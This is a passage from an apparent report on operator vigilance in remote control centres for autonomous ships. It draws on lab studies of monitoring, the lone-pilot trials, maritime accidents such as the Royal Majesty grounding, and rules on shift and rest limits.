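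Half of the participants worked in a "sterile" room, where they could do nothing unrelated to the task. The US aviation regulator introduced a similar rule against distractions in cockpits in 1981, after a series of accidents. The other participants could use the internet, their phones and books. The researchers coded video of the participants to estimate where their attention was. Everyone received $200, and the best performer received another $250.

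Participants spent 49% of their time attending only to the main display, 7% dividing their attention between it and something else, and 44% completely distracted and unable to see it. Thornburg and colleagues say that Hart found similar proportions in a 2010 thesis on low workload among people supervising networks of unmanned vehicles. Participants in the sterile room were also distracted, often by looking around the laboratory, so banning phones from a control centre may not keep operators watching their screens.

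Only 22 of the 36 participants cleared the alarm, and they took 51 minutes on average. The figures below are calculated from the percentages that Thornburg and colleagues report.

| Alarm sounded after | Time left in the session | Cleared, sterile room | Cleared, distractions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 3.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

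Overall, 14 of 18 people cleared the alarm in the sterile room, compared with 8 of 18 in the room with phones and books. The difference is just statistically significant and fits the idea that monitoring becomes harder when something more interesting is within reach. People with access to phones and books divided their attention more often, but they were not distracted for significantly more of the time. Being absorbed in something else may do more harm than glancing away from time to time, although with groups this small, the difference in success could also be partly due to chance.

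Success fell from 11 of 12 people to 7 of 12 and then to 4 of 12 as the wait grew longer. This appears to be a larger effect than distraction had, but the groups that waited longer also had less time to finish. The last group had only half an hour before the session ended, while the people who succeeded took 51 minutes on average, so many in that group might have cleared the alarm with as much time as the first group. Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the drop between the first two groups. That drop is weak evidence by itself, with a p-value of about 0.16 on an exact test, and the second group also had an hour less to finish than the first.

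How distracted people were before the alarm did not reliably predict how they performed afterwards. Some people may be able to let their attention wander and still recover quickly. The result could also reflect the researchers' use of gaze direction to measure attention, since the gorilla experiment showed that people can look straight at something without noticing it. None of the participants had worked in a nuclear plant, and their training lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Thornburg and colleagues suspect that the brief training and confusing written procedures increased the differences between people.

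For an operator ashore, the experiment most closely resembles a handover. The alarm alerted participants to the fault, so the experiment measured how well they diagnosed and fixed it after a long wait, not whether they would have found it unaided. Participants also had occasional tasks during the wait, with a question appearing in a message box every 20 minutes and readings to record every half hour.

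### Alone at the controls of an airliner

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has considered letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps. For that work, the German Aerospace Centre tested crews in a realistic Airbus A320 simulator. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) reports the results for five crews, each with a captain and a first officer. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat. This resembles monitoring an autonomous ship from shore in that a qualified professional supervises reliable automation with little to do and nobody to talk to.

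Two captains flew alone for the full two and a half hours. The other three had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes, when air traffic control announced that the destination airport had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The first two captains and their first officers faced the same events, but only after both pilots had been back on duty for more than half an hour.

The two captains who completed the long spell became sleepy quickly. Their average rating on the Karolinska scale was 5.0 when they began flying alone, 8.0 half an hour later and 8.5 after an hour and a half. Over the same period, boredom rose from 4.5 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale, and perceived workload fell to the lowest possible value. At two hours, average sleepiness dropped to 5.5 and boredom to 3.0, while workload rose slightly. The two captains' sleepiness ratings were far apart by then, so the average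 is a poor guide to how sleepy either of them felt.

Across both conditions, four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. Several believed they had briefly fallen asleep, but the researchers could not check because they recorded brain activity only in the pilots who were supposed to be sleeping. One captain thought a bored and exhausted pilot at the controls might be a bigger danger in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up. Another thought he would soon have had to end the solo spell himself if the airport had not closed.

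The captains tried to stay alert by changing position, asking for weather updates, adjusting the lights and checking data. Some counted down the minutes to the next questionnaire, which suggests that the ratings gave them something to wait for. They also moved around less and used the radio less than they would have liked because they were afraid of waking their colleague. One captain became less tired once the solo spell ended, and credited the extra work, conversation and company. The technician in the Massterly trial expected the job to be lonely without the crews aboard, and that loneliness may affect alertness as well as morale.

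Lack of sleep is an obvious alternative explanation for these results. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after sleeping three to four hours, and could not use caffeine or food to stay awake as they normally would. The study did not compare them with two pilots flying the same route together, so it is unclear how much of the sleepiness came from being alone, from the monotony or from the short night. Li's participants, who had work to do and finished by 23:00, averaged below 5 on the same scale even in the evening session. The difference between the studies illustrates how much a result can depend on the time of day and on prior sleep.

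All five crews dealt with the engine fire, and the time-critical steps took about as long in both conditions. In one of the crews that had ended the solo period early, the first officer did not feel fit to act after waking, so the captain also did his tasks. These results do not show that the captains would have noticed a subtle problem while alone, because an engine fire sets off a warning and those who flew alone the longest faced it with an alert colleague beside them. The announcement about the airport came over the radio, and the experimenters were ready to prompt any captain who did not act on it within a minute.

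Fatigue also varied between pilots. Some had been reporting severe fatigue when the engine fire occurred, while one first officer had rated his sleepiness at only 2 or 3 throughout and another had stayed at 7 under similar conditions. A shift pattern based on an average operator could be too demanding for some and needlessly cautious for others. Ten pilots are far too few to estimate how common each response is, and the researchers could not tell in advance which pilots would be sleepier.

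### The watch that remains untested

An experiment that reproduced the conditions of an ocean watch would have an experienced operator monitor several ships for hours, with no need to act, and then test whether she detected a hazard that raised no alarm. The hazard would have to be her first in the experiment, because after one she would expect more. Each operator would therefore provide only one hit or miss, so the researchers would need many operators.

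If operators miss 10% of such hazards after half an hour and 30% after four hours, an experiment needs about 62 people in each group, or 124 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Together they would spend 279 hours watching screens. Fischer and colleagues, who offered no payment, advertised for ten months and found five crews, so recruiting 124 qualified navigators would be a large undertaking. Researchers could reduce the number by also measuring how long people take to respond, because a response time carries more information than a hit or a miss.

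The table compares this task with the experiments. The ferry studies tested unprompted detection after short watches. In the four-hour ship study, participants had active control and frequent breaks. The longer passive sessions took place in other industries, and alarms or announcements called people back to work.

| Experiment | Participants | Duration | Task | Main result | What it leaves open for ships |
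|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | 16 navigators and 16 gamers | 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring | Supervise one or three ferries, then avoid a collision | Longer monitoring had minor effects; three ferries and less time made performance worse | Detection after hours of monitoring |
| *Gorillas on a boat* | 32 navigators and gamers | 5 or 30 minutes | Supervise one or three ferries | 16 people missed the gorilla, and 12 of them had looked at it | Whether people miss real hazards as often |
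| Man, Weber and colleagues | 6 | A series of scenarios | Monitor and control unmanned cargo ships | Limits on what operators could perceive | The effect of time on task |
| Li and colleagues | 6 navigation postgraduates | Two sessions of 4 hours | Control one container ship, with an event every half hour | Sleepiness levelled off after about 1.5 hours; some reactions were slower in the evening | Missed hazards, passive monitoring and work after 23:00 |
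| Thornburg and colleagues | 36 novices | 4 hours | Watch a simulated reactor and respond to an alarm | Distracted 44% of the time; 22 people cleared the alarm | Detection without an alarm, and experienced operators |
| Fischer and colleagues | 5 crews of airline pilots | Up to 2.5 hours alone | Supervise an airliner in cruise | Four of five captains reported high fatigue; several believed they had dozed off | Detection by a lone operator, and the effect of a full night's sleep |

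## What do accidents and work aboard crewed ships show?

Officers on crewed ships already keep the long, quiet watches that are expensive to stage in a simulator. Accidents on these ships show how experienced people can overlook a problem for hours, though not how often this happens. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documented an especially clear case in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

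### The Royal Majesty's lost satellite signal

The cruise ship left St George's, Bermuda, around noon on 9 June 1995 for a voyage of about 41 hours to Boston. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour, the antenna cable had separated at its connector, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. From then on, the autopilot did not correct for wind and current. The ship drifted sideways at about half a knot, and at 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles west of its intended track. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt.

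The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp and with the abbreviations SOL and DR, which it showed in small letters until after the grounding. But it stood in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch probably could not hear the chirp, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark, so the console went on showing the ship on its track.

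As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

According to the NTSB, the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, roughly the whole voyage up to the grounding. The satellite signal had been missing for a little over 33 hours. Three officers rotated, four hours on watch and eight off, so the abbreviations SOL and DR were visible on the small screen during nine successive watches. About once an hour, the officer on duty read the ship's coordinates from that screen and plotted them on a chart. All three officers knew what the abbreviations meant, but they testified that they had not seen them.

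Time on task explains little of this, because each officer missed the abbreviations at the start of a watch as well as at the end. Sleepiness does not explain much either. The officer on duty at the grounding had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more, and the investigators ruled out fatigue.

### Checks that relied on the same receiver

The hourly plots repeated the GPS receiver's error, so they did not check the autopilot, although they appeared to. The master telephoned or visited the bridge several times during a watch. He compared the plotted positions with the map on the radar display, and they agreed because both came from the GPS receiver.

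The ship also had an independent check on its position, a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, the real error by then would have been 14 or 15 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. The depth alarm did not help either, because someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in port. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

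That evening, the chief officer saw a radar echo about when and where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he didn't tell the master or the second officer, who relieved him at 20:00, that he hadn't identified it. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and shortly afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The second officer never saw the next buoy. When the master asked about it at 21:45 and again at about 22:00, he said he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track. A few minutes after the master left the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. According to the lookouts, the second officer acknowledged each report but took no action.

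The lookouts noticed signs of trouble and reported them, but the officer in charge trusted his display more. In a laboratory vigilance test, the lookouts' reports would have counted as hits. The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on automation among the probable causes, along with poor training, flaws in the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs.

The officers' experience had encouraged this reliance. The system had been reliable for more than three years, and the autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. During earlier interruptions, the GPS position had usually jumped far enough to set off the autopilot's alarm, so the crew had learned to wait for the alarm instead of reading the receiver. Shore operators could come to depend on red flags in the same way.

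Moray and Inagaki's objection that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency is weaker here than in most accidents. Both receivers were in the chart room, where the officers already went every hour to plot a position. Comparing them would have taken very little time, and an error near Nantucket Shoals could have been disastrous. Never comparing them effectively therefore seems very unlikely to have been the best use of the officers' time.

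### Sleep, distraction and absence in recent accidents

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate at about 16 knots off the Humber estuary in England. Mark Angelo Pernia, a seaman on the Solong, died. gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report* summarises the first findings of the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). Visibility in the area was patchy, and the master, Vladimir Motin, had been alone on watch for two and three-quarter hours.

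The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Boxship Solong Convicted of Manslaughter for Deadly Allision* (2026) reports that the captain told the court he had not fallen asleep or left the bridge. He said he had at first taken the tanker for a slow-moving ship, and that when he tried to take manual control, he pressed the wrong button and left the autopilot on. Prosecutors argued that the tanker had been visible on radar for over half an hour and that he waited until it was one nautical mile away. At 16 knots, that left him less than four minutes.

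A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter in February 2026, and Mr Justice Baker sentenced him to six years in prison. In his sentencing remarks, *R v Vladimir Motin* (2026), Baker concluded that Motin was unaware of the danger until just about the moment of impact, rather than having noticed it earlier and reacted incompetently.

This establishes a failure to keep a lookout but not its cause. The remarks contain no finding that Motin slept, left the bridge or was absorbed in something else, or that the autopilot had made him inattentive. They do establish that he routinely sailed without the bridge watch alarm, which sounds if nobody on the bridge responds within a set time. Baker attributed this to "complacency and arrogance", meaning disregard for a safety rule rather than infrequent checks of an automated system. He did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision.

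Sleep clearly contributed to the grounding of another container ship, the NCL Salten, near Trondheim at 05:06 on 22 May 2025. The second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch, according to *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025). The ship was travelling at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin.

The second officer had taken over from the captain at midnight. The captain had left the watch alarm off and taken its key with him, so nobody else could switch it on. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, his lawyer argued in court that the ship's speed meant it might have grounded even with the alarm on. At 16 knots a ship covers about half a kilometre every minute, so the argument depends on when the officer fell asleep and how soon the alarm would have woken him.

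The captain pleaded guilty and received a 30-day suspended sentence in August 2026. He explained that a problem with the ship's cargo and draught had occupied him during the change of watch and he forgot the alarm, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. The second officer still denied criminal negligence in late July, according to NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026). These accounts do not show how much the second officer had slept beforehand. He had been on watch alone for five hours, at night, and any of these conditions could have made him drowsy.

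In a third accident, the tanker Hafnia Nile hit an anchored tanker, Ceres I, in the South China Sea in July 2024, and one person died. The Maritime Executive's *Singapore Cites Fatigue, Manning and Safety Culture in Fatal 2024 Accident* (2026) summarises the final report that Singapore's investigators issued in December 2025. Hafnia Nile's second mate had gone behind a curtain into the chartroom to write two reports that could have waited until the next day, leaving a seaman alone in the wheelhouse. The crew had spotted Ceres I more than six miles away and assumed there was little danger. The mate returned about a minute before the collision. He had reported only two hours of rest in 38.5 hours, and the investigators concluded that he was probably tired.

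The waters were busy, so the watch was hardly underloaded. The case is still relevant to shore operators, who will have paperwork and other ships to attend to after deciding that a distant vessel is harmless.

| Accident | Sleep or fatigue | Distraction | Absence | Reliance on automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Investigators ruled out fatigue | None identified | Officers were on watch | Established |
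| Solong | Master denied sleeping; no finding in the sentencing remarks | No finding | Master denied leaving; no finding | No finding |
| NCL Salten | Officer admitted falling asleep | Captain said it made him forget the alarm | None reported | Not established |
| Hafnia Nile | Officer probably tired | Non-urgent paperwork | Officer was in the chartroom | None reported |

Only the Royal Majesty investigation established over-reliance on automation as a cause. The recent cases show that a person alone on watch can fall asleep, leave their post or fail to notice a ship ahead, but they do not show that automation was responsible.

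### Do humans make poor monitors?

In the *MAIB Annual Report* for 2024 (MAIB, 2025), the chief inspector, Andrew Moll, wrote that recent collisions showed a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age". He said that "humans do not make good monitors" and that people with too little stimulation will find something else to do. He added that they can also be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of danger, citing a joint study of electronic chart systems by Danish and British investigators.

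The statement is worth taking seriously because MAIB's investigators have examined many accidents in detail, and it agrees with the laboratory research. But it is a judgement about a pattern rather than a measurement of how well officers monitor. According to Riviera (2025), Moll's examples included the Solong collision and one between the Verity and the Polesie, which MAIB was still investigating. He wrote before the Solong trial, and the later sentencing remarks neither confirm nor rule out that Motin was under-stimulated. Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025) reports that MAIB intended to explore the problem in future investigations.

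In MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), Kalevi Tervo of ABB, an engineering company that develops automated lookouts, argues that an electronic lookout is most useful in good weather on open sea, when boredom and fatigue can lead crews to make mistakes. He also suggests that the bridge could sometimes be left unattended. ABB has an interest in these conclusions. The Royal Majesty also had good weather and mostly open water, and the equipment that failed was the equipment its officers trusted most. An electronic lookout would help with such a fault only if it did not depend on the same source of information.

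### Everyday work on automated ferries

Accidents are rare, so researchers also study ordinary shifts. In *From captain to button-presser*, Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022) interviewed five operators of ferries that had recently received automated navigation systems. The operators described moving into a backup role, starting the automation with a button and stepping in when something went wrong. The researchers found that the change led to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and friction within the organisation. The study was small and covered how the job feels and is organised, but it did not measure how many hazards the operators miss.

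For *Adopt or adapt?* (2023), Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik spent nine days aboard six Norwegian car ferries and interviewed 33 crew members, including 19 bridge officers. The ferries followed a planned route automatically. As they neared the quay, an alarm prompted the navigator to take manual control or start automatic docking. If nobody responded after several alarms, the ferry stopped and held its position.

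Navigators found that they could dock more smoothly by ignoring some of these alarms. One captain said he preferred to take over after three or four. Crews also found that if they ignored every alarm, the ferry would stay in place while they waited their turn at the quay. No manual or company procedure described this use of the system, but it freed crews from making constant small adjustments and let them focus more on the lookout.

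A navigator who leaves an alarm unanswered on these ferries could therefore be fully attentive. A remote operations centre that measured vigilance by response times might mistake this practised shortcut for a lapse. It might also miss a real lapse, because a crew that has learned to let three alarms pass may do the same when an alarm sounds for an unfamiliar reason, and both cases look the same at first from the outside.

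The navigators shared such methods by telephone, often while two ferries were sailing in parallel, and sometimes called each other just because they were bored. Mackworth's observers recovered after a telephone call, so these conversations may help navigators stay alert, although Aalberg and colleagues did not measure this. A call could also distract a navigator from watching the water.

Training was largely informal, and only one of the three ferry connections required a formal course in the automated systems. On one ferry, the crew itself had decided that newcomers must master the autopilot, automatic crossing and manual sailing. This gave each new navigator some manual practice. A shore operator who had never worked aboard would get such practice only if her centre provided it.

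### What accident files leave out

Marine accident files, like the US database of aviation safety reports, leave out the trips that ended well. If an officer notices a failed antenna during the first watch and reconnects it, nobody writes an accident report. The files can therefore show that a certain failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

This also makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose the watch alarm was off in eight out of ten groundings. If crews leave it off on only 20% of all watches, groundings are 16 times as frequent per watch with the alarm off as with it on. If crews leave it off on 80% of watches, groundings are equally frequent with it on or off. The accident files are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a survey of ordinary watches.

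The same problem affects larger collections of accidents. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35% and poor design to about a third. We cannot calculate how much either raises the risk without knowing how common both are on ships that arrive safely.

Testimony is another weak point, because people describe their watch after they know how it ended, often while facing dismissal or prosecution. The chief officer's account of comparing the Royal Majesty's receivers is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift. Motin said he had tried to avoid the tanker, but the judge concluded that he had not noticed the danger until too late. A court, unlike an experimenter, has to decide whether someone is to blame, and it can do that without working out whether his attention declined over the watch or was poor from the start.

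Fatigue complicates the evidence further. When the fishing vessel Stian-Andre was lost near Øksfjord in Norway in 2020, its skipper had fallen asleep while an automatic system steered. In NSIA's *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre outside Øksfjord* (2021), Norway's accident investigators attributed this to lack of sleep, the time of day and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. They also thought that steering manually on the approach to port would have helped him stay awake. Automation had therefore removed a task that might have protected a tired man, but the accident doesn't show that automation makes a rested person drowsy.

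Baird Maritime's *MAIB* reports a similar difficulty with the trawler Crystal Stream, which struck an underwater obstruction off Scotland just after midnight in June 2025. The skipper was alone on watch, and investigators thought it highly likely that his schedule over the previous week had left him fatigued. Cases like these are good evidence that tired people should not keep watch alone, but we can learn little from them about a rested operator on a quiet day. The Royal Majesty is a closer comparison for that situation.

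### From the bridge to a room ashore

A shore operator would have lacked several of the cues that the Royal Majesty's officers received. The second officer switched to manual steering when the ship suddenly veered and heeled, about five minutes before it grounded. The master felt the movement at his desk and ran to the bridge. An operator ashore would not feel the ship move, so her displays would have to show an unexpected heel or change of course prominently enough for her to notice. An uncrewed ship would also have no lookouts to report the red lights, and a camera would help only if a person or program recognised that the lights did not belong there.

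People on other vessels can also provide information. Fishermen noticed the cruise ship in an area where such ships rarely went, and one of them radioed it about an hour and 40 minutes before the grounding. The call conveyed no urgency, and the fishermen were also talking to each other in Portuguese on the same channel. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond. A centre would have to relay such calls ashore, and an operator with six ships might find it even harder to tell that a call was meant for her.

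The shore is safer in other respects. Motin and the NCL Salten's second officer were each alone, so nobody could see that something was wrong. In a staffed control room, a colleague can notice that an operator has fallen asleep or left her desk, and a relief operator can take over. The operator can also sleep at home between shifts, although night work will still make her sleepy.

Having other people on the bridge gives less protection against a convincing but false display. The Royal Majesty's second officer had two lookouts with him and a master who called or visited repeatedly. The master still left the bridge reassured 15 minutes before the grounding, partly because the second officer had misinformed him about the buoy and partly because the map he looked at contained the same error. A supervisor ashore who glances at the operator's screen could be misled in the same way, so her checks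 should include a position source that the operator's display does not use.

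## How long should a spell of monitoring last, and how long a shift?

In a staffed control room, colleagues can relieve an operator before her attention fails, so managers have to decide how often to do so. That depends on how many minutes she has been watching without a break, how many hours she has been on duty, and the time of day together with any sleep she has missed. Limiting one of these does little to reduce the effects of the others.

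### What a break restores

Mackworth tested breaks by having observers alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. They detected about as many signals in later spells as in the first, so the benefit of a rest lasted through the next half hour. The experiment cannot show whether it would have lasted longer, because every spell ended after half an hour. An operator who returns from a break probably goes through the same early decline again.

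A centre loses less working time when an operator changes task than when they rest, but the evidence that changing task helps is mixed. Ariga and Lleras (2011) had people look for slightly shortened lines on a screen for 40 minutes. One group also memorised some digits and had to stop twice to say whether a digit was among them. Their performance held steady, while it declined among people who did the line task without interruption. However, *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) found that people recovered more after a complete rest than after switching to another task.

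The results may differ because the interruptions were of different kinds. Checking a digit takes a few seconds, whereas a longer task takes effort itself. Moving an operator from three ships to three others would probably help least, because she would still be looking for the same faint signals on the same kind of screen. A centre that counts such a move as a break may overestimate how rested its operators are.

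### Time limits in other workplaces

Airport security has one of the few legal limits on continuous watching. Under the European Commission's 2015 aviation security regulation, people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall not normally spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images. The limit applies only when bags arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

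Buser and colleagues (2023) tested the 20-minute limit on screening bags in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a four-month study at an international airport. Twenty-two screeners inspected bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. The longer spells did not reduce the hit rate when the workload was low or average. When it was high, screeners worked faster as time went on and missed more. Buser and colleagues suggested that regulators consider extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes.

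The study may not justify hour-long spells on a quiet ship watch, because it is better evidence of how long people can keep inspecting than of how long they can wait for something to happen. A screener with a light workload still has to decide about every bag, while a shore operator may have nothing to decide all morning.

Dynamic positioning is closer to the work of a remote operations centre. A computer controls the thrusters to hold the ship in place, for instance beside an oil platform, while an operator watches for trouble. These operators commonly work in pairs and take turns at the desk, often for an hour at a time. This shows that hourly rotation is workable over a long shift, but not that an hour is the right length, since the figure may come from custom and staffing rather than measurements of attention.

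### Alertness over a whole shift

Air traffic controllers take regular breaks, so studying them can show what happens to alertness when nobody watches for very long without a break. *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues, 2026) analyses 471 three-minute tests that 17 controllers took before their shifts, during a scheduled break and afterwards. A signal appeared every three seconds, and the controllers pressed a button as quickly as they could.

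Controllers reacted significantly more slowly after the shift than before it and had more lapses (responses that took over half a second). They still missed very few signals, and misses did not increase. Drogoul and colleagues suggest that tired controllers gave up speed to preserve accuracy.

They call the slowing a time-on-task effect, but in monitoring terms it is an effect of hours on duty, because the controllers had breaks during the shift. The slowing suggests that breaks do not fully prevent a decline over the day. Reactions at the break did not differ significantly from those before the shift, so much of the slowing may have come later. But small differences would be hard to detect because, judging from the statistics, only 14 controllers had complete data for these comparisons.

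The controllers felt much sleepier on night shifts, but on most measures their performance did not differ significantly between day and night. The researchers may have hidden a difference by the way they grouped the shifts, because "daytime" included shifts that began at about 04:00, which forced people to get up in the middle of the night. "Nighttime" also included evening shifts that ended at midnight.

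Drogoul and colleagues also compared the controllers with 36 healthy young adults who had been awake for 20 hours. Even before starting work, the controllers reacted more slowly than this group, which the researchers took as a sign of accumulated fatigue. Age could also explain the difference, because reactions slow with age and the controllers averaged 42 years old, compared with 23 for the young adults. The study did not control for how much the controllers had slept. If the researchers are right, limiting the length of each shift would not be enough, because some people would arrive already impaired.

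Vessel traffic operators, who monitor ships on screens from shore and advise them by radio, do a more closely related job. *Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* (2023) followed 23 of them at two Spanish rescue coordination centres. They worked in pairs, with seven-hour shifts in the daytime and ten-hour shifts at night, and had three days off after every three shifts. They rated their sleepiness, fatigue and workload every hour, and pressed a button on a phone whenever an alarm sounded, about every 15 minutes.

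Operators who rated their mental workload higher also reported more fatigue, especially at night. Fatigue rose less during the shift among those who said they usually slept more. Both findings are correlations, and tired people may find the same work harder. The night watch was also three hours longer than the others, so its length may explain some of its effect. Fatigue on a busy traffic desk also differs from boredom while monitoring an empty ocean. In addition, the regular alarm gave the operators a small task that a shore operator would not have.

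Neither study shows whether eight hours is safe and twelve is not, because neither compared shifts that differed only in length. They better support caution about night work, at least as far as sleepiness goes, which agrees with what Li's student navigators reported in their evening sessions.

### Why lawful rest can leave people tired

The main international limits on seafarers' working hours come from STCW, the convention on their training and watchkeeping. Seafarers must have at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days. They may split a day's rest into no more than two periods, one of which must last at least six hours.

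A roster of six hours on watch and six off satisfies all these conditions. It provides two six-hour rest periods a day, for a total of 12 hours a day and 84 a week. But crew also have to wash, eat and get ready for the next watch during each rest period. If that takes an hour and a half, they can sleep for at most four and a half hours at a time.

Project HORIZON, a European study that reported in 2012, compared two watch patterns among experienced deck and engineer officers, who spent a week on simulated voyages with bridge, engine-room and cargo duties. Officers on six-hour watches slept less and were sleepier than those who worked four hours on and eight off. Under both patterns, some officers fell asleep on watch, although they knew researchers were observing them.

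A shore operator has longer unbroken periods off, but she also has to travel. Suppose she works from 20:00 to 08:00 and lives an hour away. She is home from 09:00 to 19:00, and after meals and other needs she has perhaps seven and a half hours for bed. She has to sleep in daylight, when her body clock makes sleep harder. An inspector checking her timesheet would count all 12 hours off duty as rest and find no breach.

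Her first night shift may be the worst, even though her records would show a whole day off before it. If she got up at 08:00 that morning and did not nap, she will have been awake for 21 hours by 05:00, longer than the comparison group in the controllers' study had been.

Rest-hour rules limit working hours and prevent some extreme schedules, but following them does not show whether operators slept, or at what time of day. To find out, a centre will have to ask them about their recent sleep, and let them decline a watch without penalty if they have slept badly.

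### What the rules require ashore

IMO invites governments to apply its non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from 1 July 2026. The code covers cargo ships and their remote operations centres. It calls for enough staff to avoid fatigue, "sufficient hours of rest", and watchkeeping duties "designed to maintain operational attentiveness". None of its 24 chapters sets a maximum length for continuous monitoring or for the shifts of people ashore.

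The limits on seafarers' hours do not automatically apply to operators ashore. STCW covers people serving aboard seagoing ships, and the Maritime Labour Convention, which has similar rules on hours, defines a seafarer as someone who works aboard. Under the new code, a ship's flag state may, but need not, treat the centre as an extension of the bridge or engine room, so that STCW's watchkeeping provisions can apply there too. According to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*, the safety committee reaffirmed the word "may" when it finalised the text.

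A centre that runs several ships needs a safe manning document for each, and every flag state involved must approve its master plan for watches. If one state extends the limits on seafarers' working hours to the centre and another doesn't, operators at neighbouring desks could have different rights to rest. The centre could avoid this by applying the stricter limits to everyone.

IMO is more specific about what should happen before a watch. Remote operators should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and centre before they take responsibility. If a centre's operators are approved for one ship, adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval. Both provisions help with workload and preparation, but an operator who begins well informed may still lose concentration after an hour.

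Another United Nations agency, the International Labour Organization (ILO), oversees rules on seafarers' hours. Maritimafrica reports plans for a joint meeting of the ILO and the IMO's member states to review the two sets of rules and possibly align them where they overlap. It is unclear whether the review will cover people ashore. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions, thinks further cuts in crew may call for a new chapter of the Maritime Labour Convention. It also opposes expecting workers to be on call outside working hours, a position that would restrict how a centre could arrange its reserves.

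A binding version of the code is expected on 1 January 2032, according to Infomarine. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* says the safety committee will re-establish its working group on autonomous ships in December 2026. Under the present code, ships should store operational data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote operations. If centres also recorded when each operator sat down and how quickly she responded to alerts, regulators could base a time limit on data from real watches.

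British guidance for remotely operated workboats with nobody aboard goes further. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* (2024) tells owners to plan rest breaks throughout a watch, with fresh air and natural light, and to consider "screen fatigue" as well as ordinary fatigue. Watches should overlap so that the outgoing operator can brief her relief fully. If a centre cannot meet its minimum manning, procedures should put the vessel into a safe state until it can. The guidance does not specify how many minutes a spell of monitoring or a break should last.

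The agency also points owners to the law for workers ashore. Britain's Working Time Regulations generally require 11 consecutive hours of rest a day and one 20-minute break in a shift longer than six hours. On those rules alone, an operator could watch for most of a 12-hour shift. Separate regulations on display screens require employers to interrupt screen work with periodic breaks or changes of activity, but don't specify how often. The British safety regulator advises that breaks of five to ten minutes every hour are better than 20 minutes every two hours, but its advice is mainly about the comfort and health of people at screens, not whether they notice rare events.

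A stricter British limit could apply at night. Night workers whose jobs involve special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain may generally work no more than eight hours in any 24. Warm and colleagues' evidence that vigilance is stressful gives a centre reason to consider in its risk assessment whether monitoring six green dashboards involves heavy mental strain, even if it doesn't look demanding.

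Training rules add little guidance on how long a spell or shift should last. The UK government expects remote operators at the relevant level to understand how to implement hours of work and rest, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* is voluntary.

| Rule or guidance | Covers operators ashore? | Longest spell of monitoring | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
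| IMO code | Yes, where a flag state applies it | No number | "Sufficient hours" |
| STCW | Only if the flag state extends it | No number | 10 hours in any 24; 77 in any seven days |
| British working-time law | Yes | No number | 11 hours a day; one 20-minute break in a shift over six hours |
| Maritime and Coastguard Agency guidance | Yes, for unmanned workboats | No number | Breaks throughout a watch |
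| European X-ray rule | No, airport screeners only | 20 minutes | 10 minutes away from the images |

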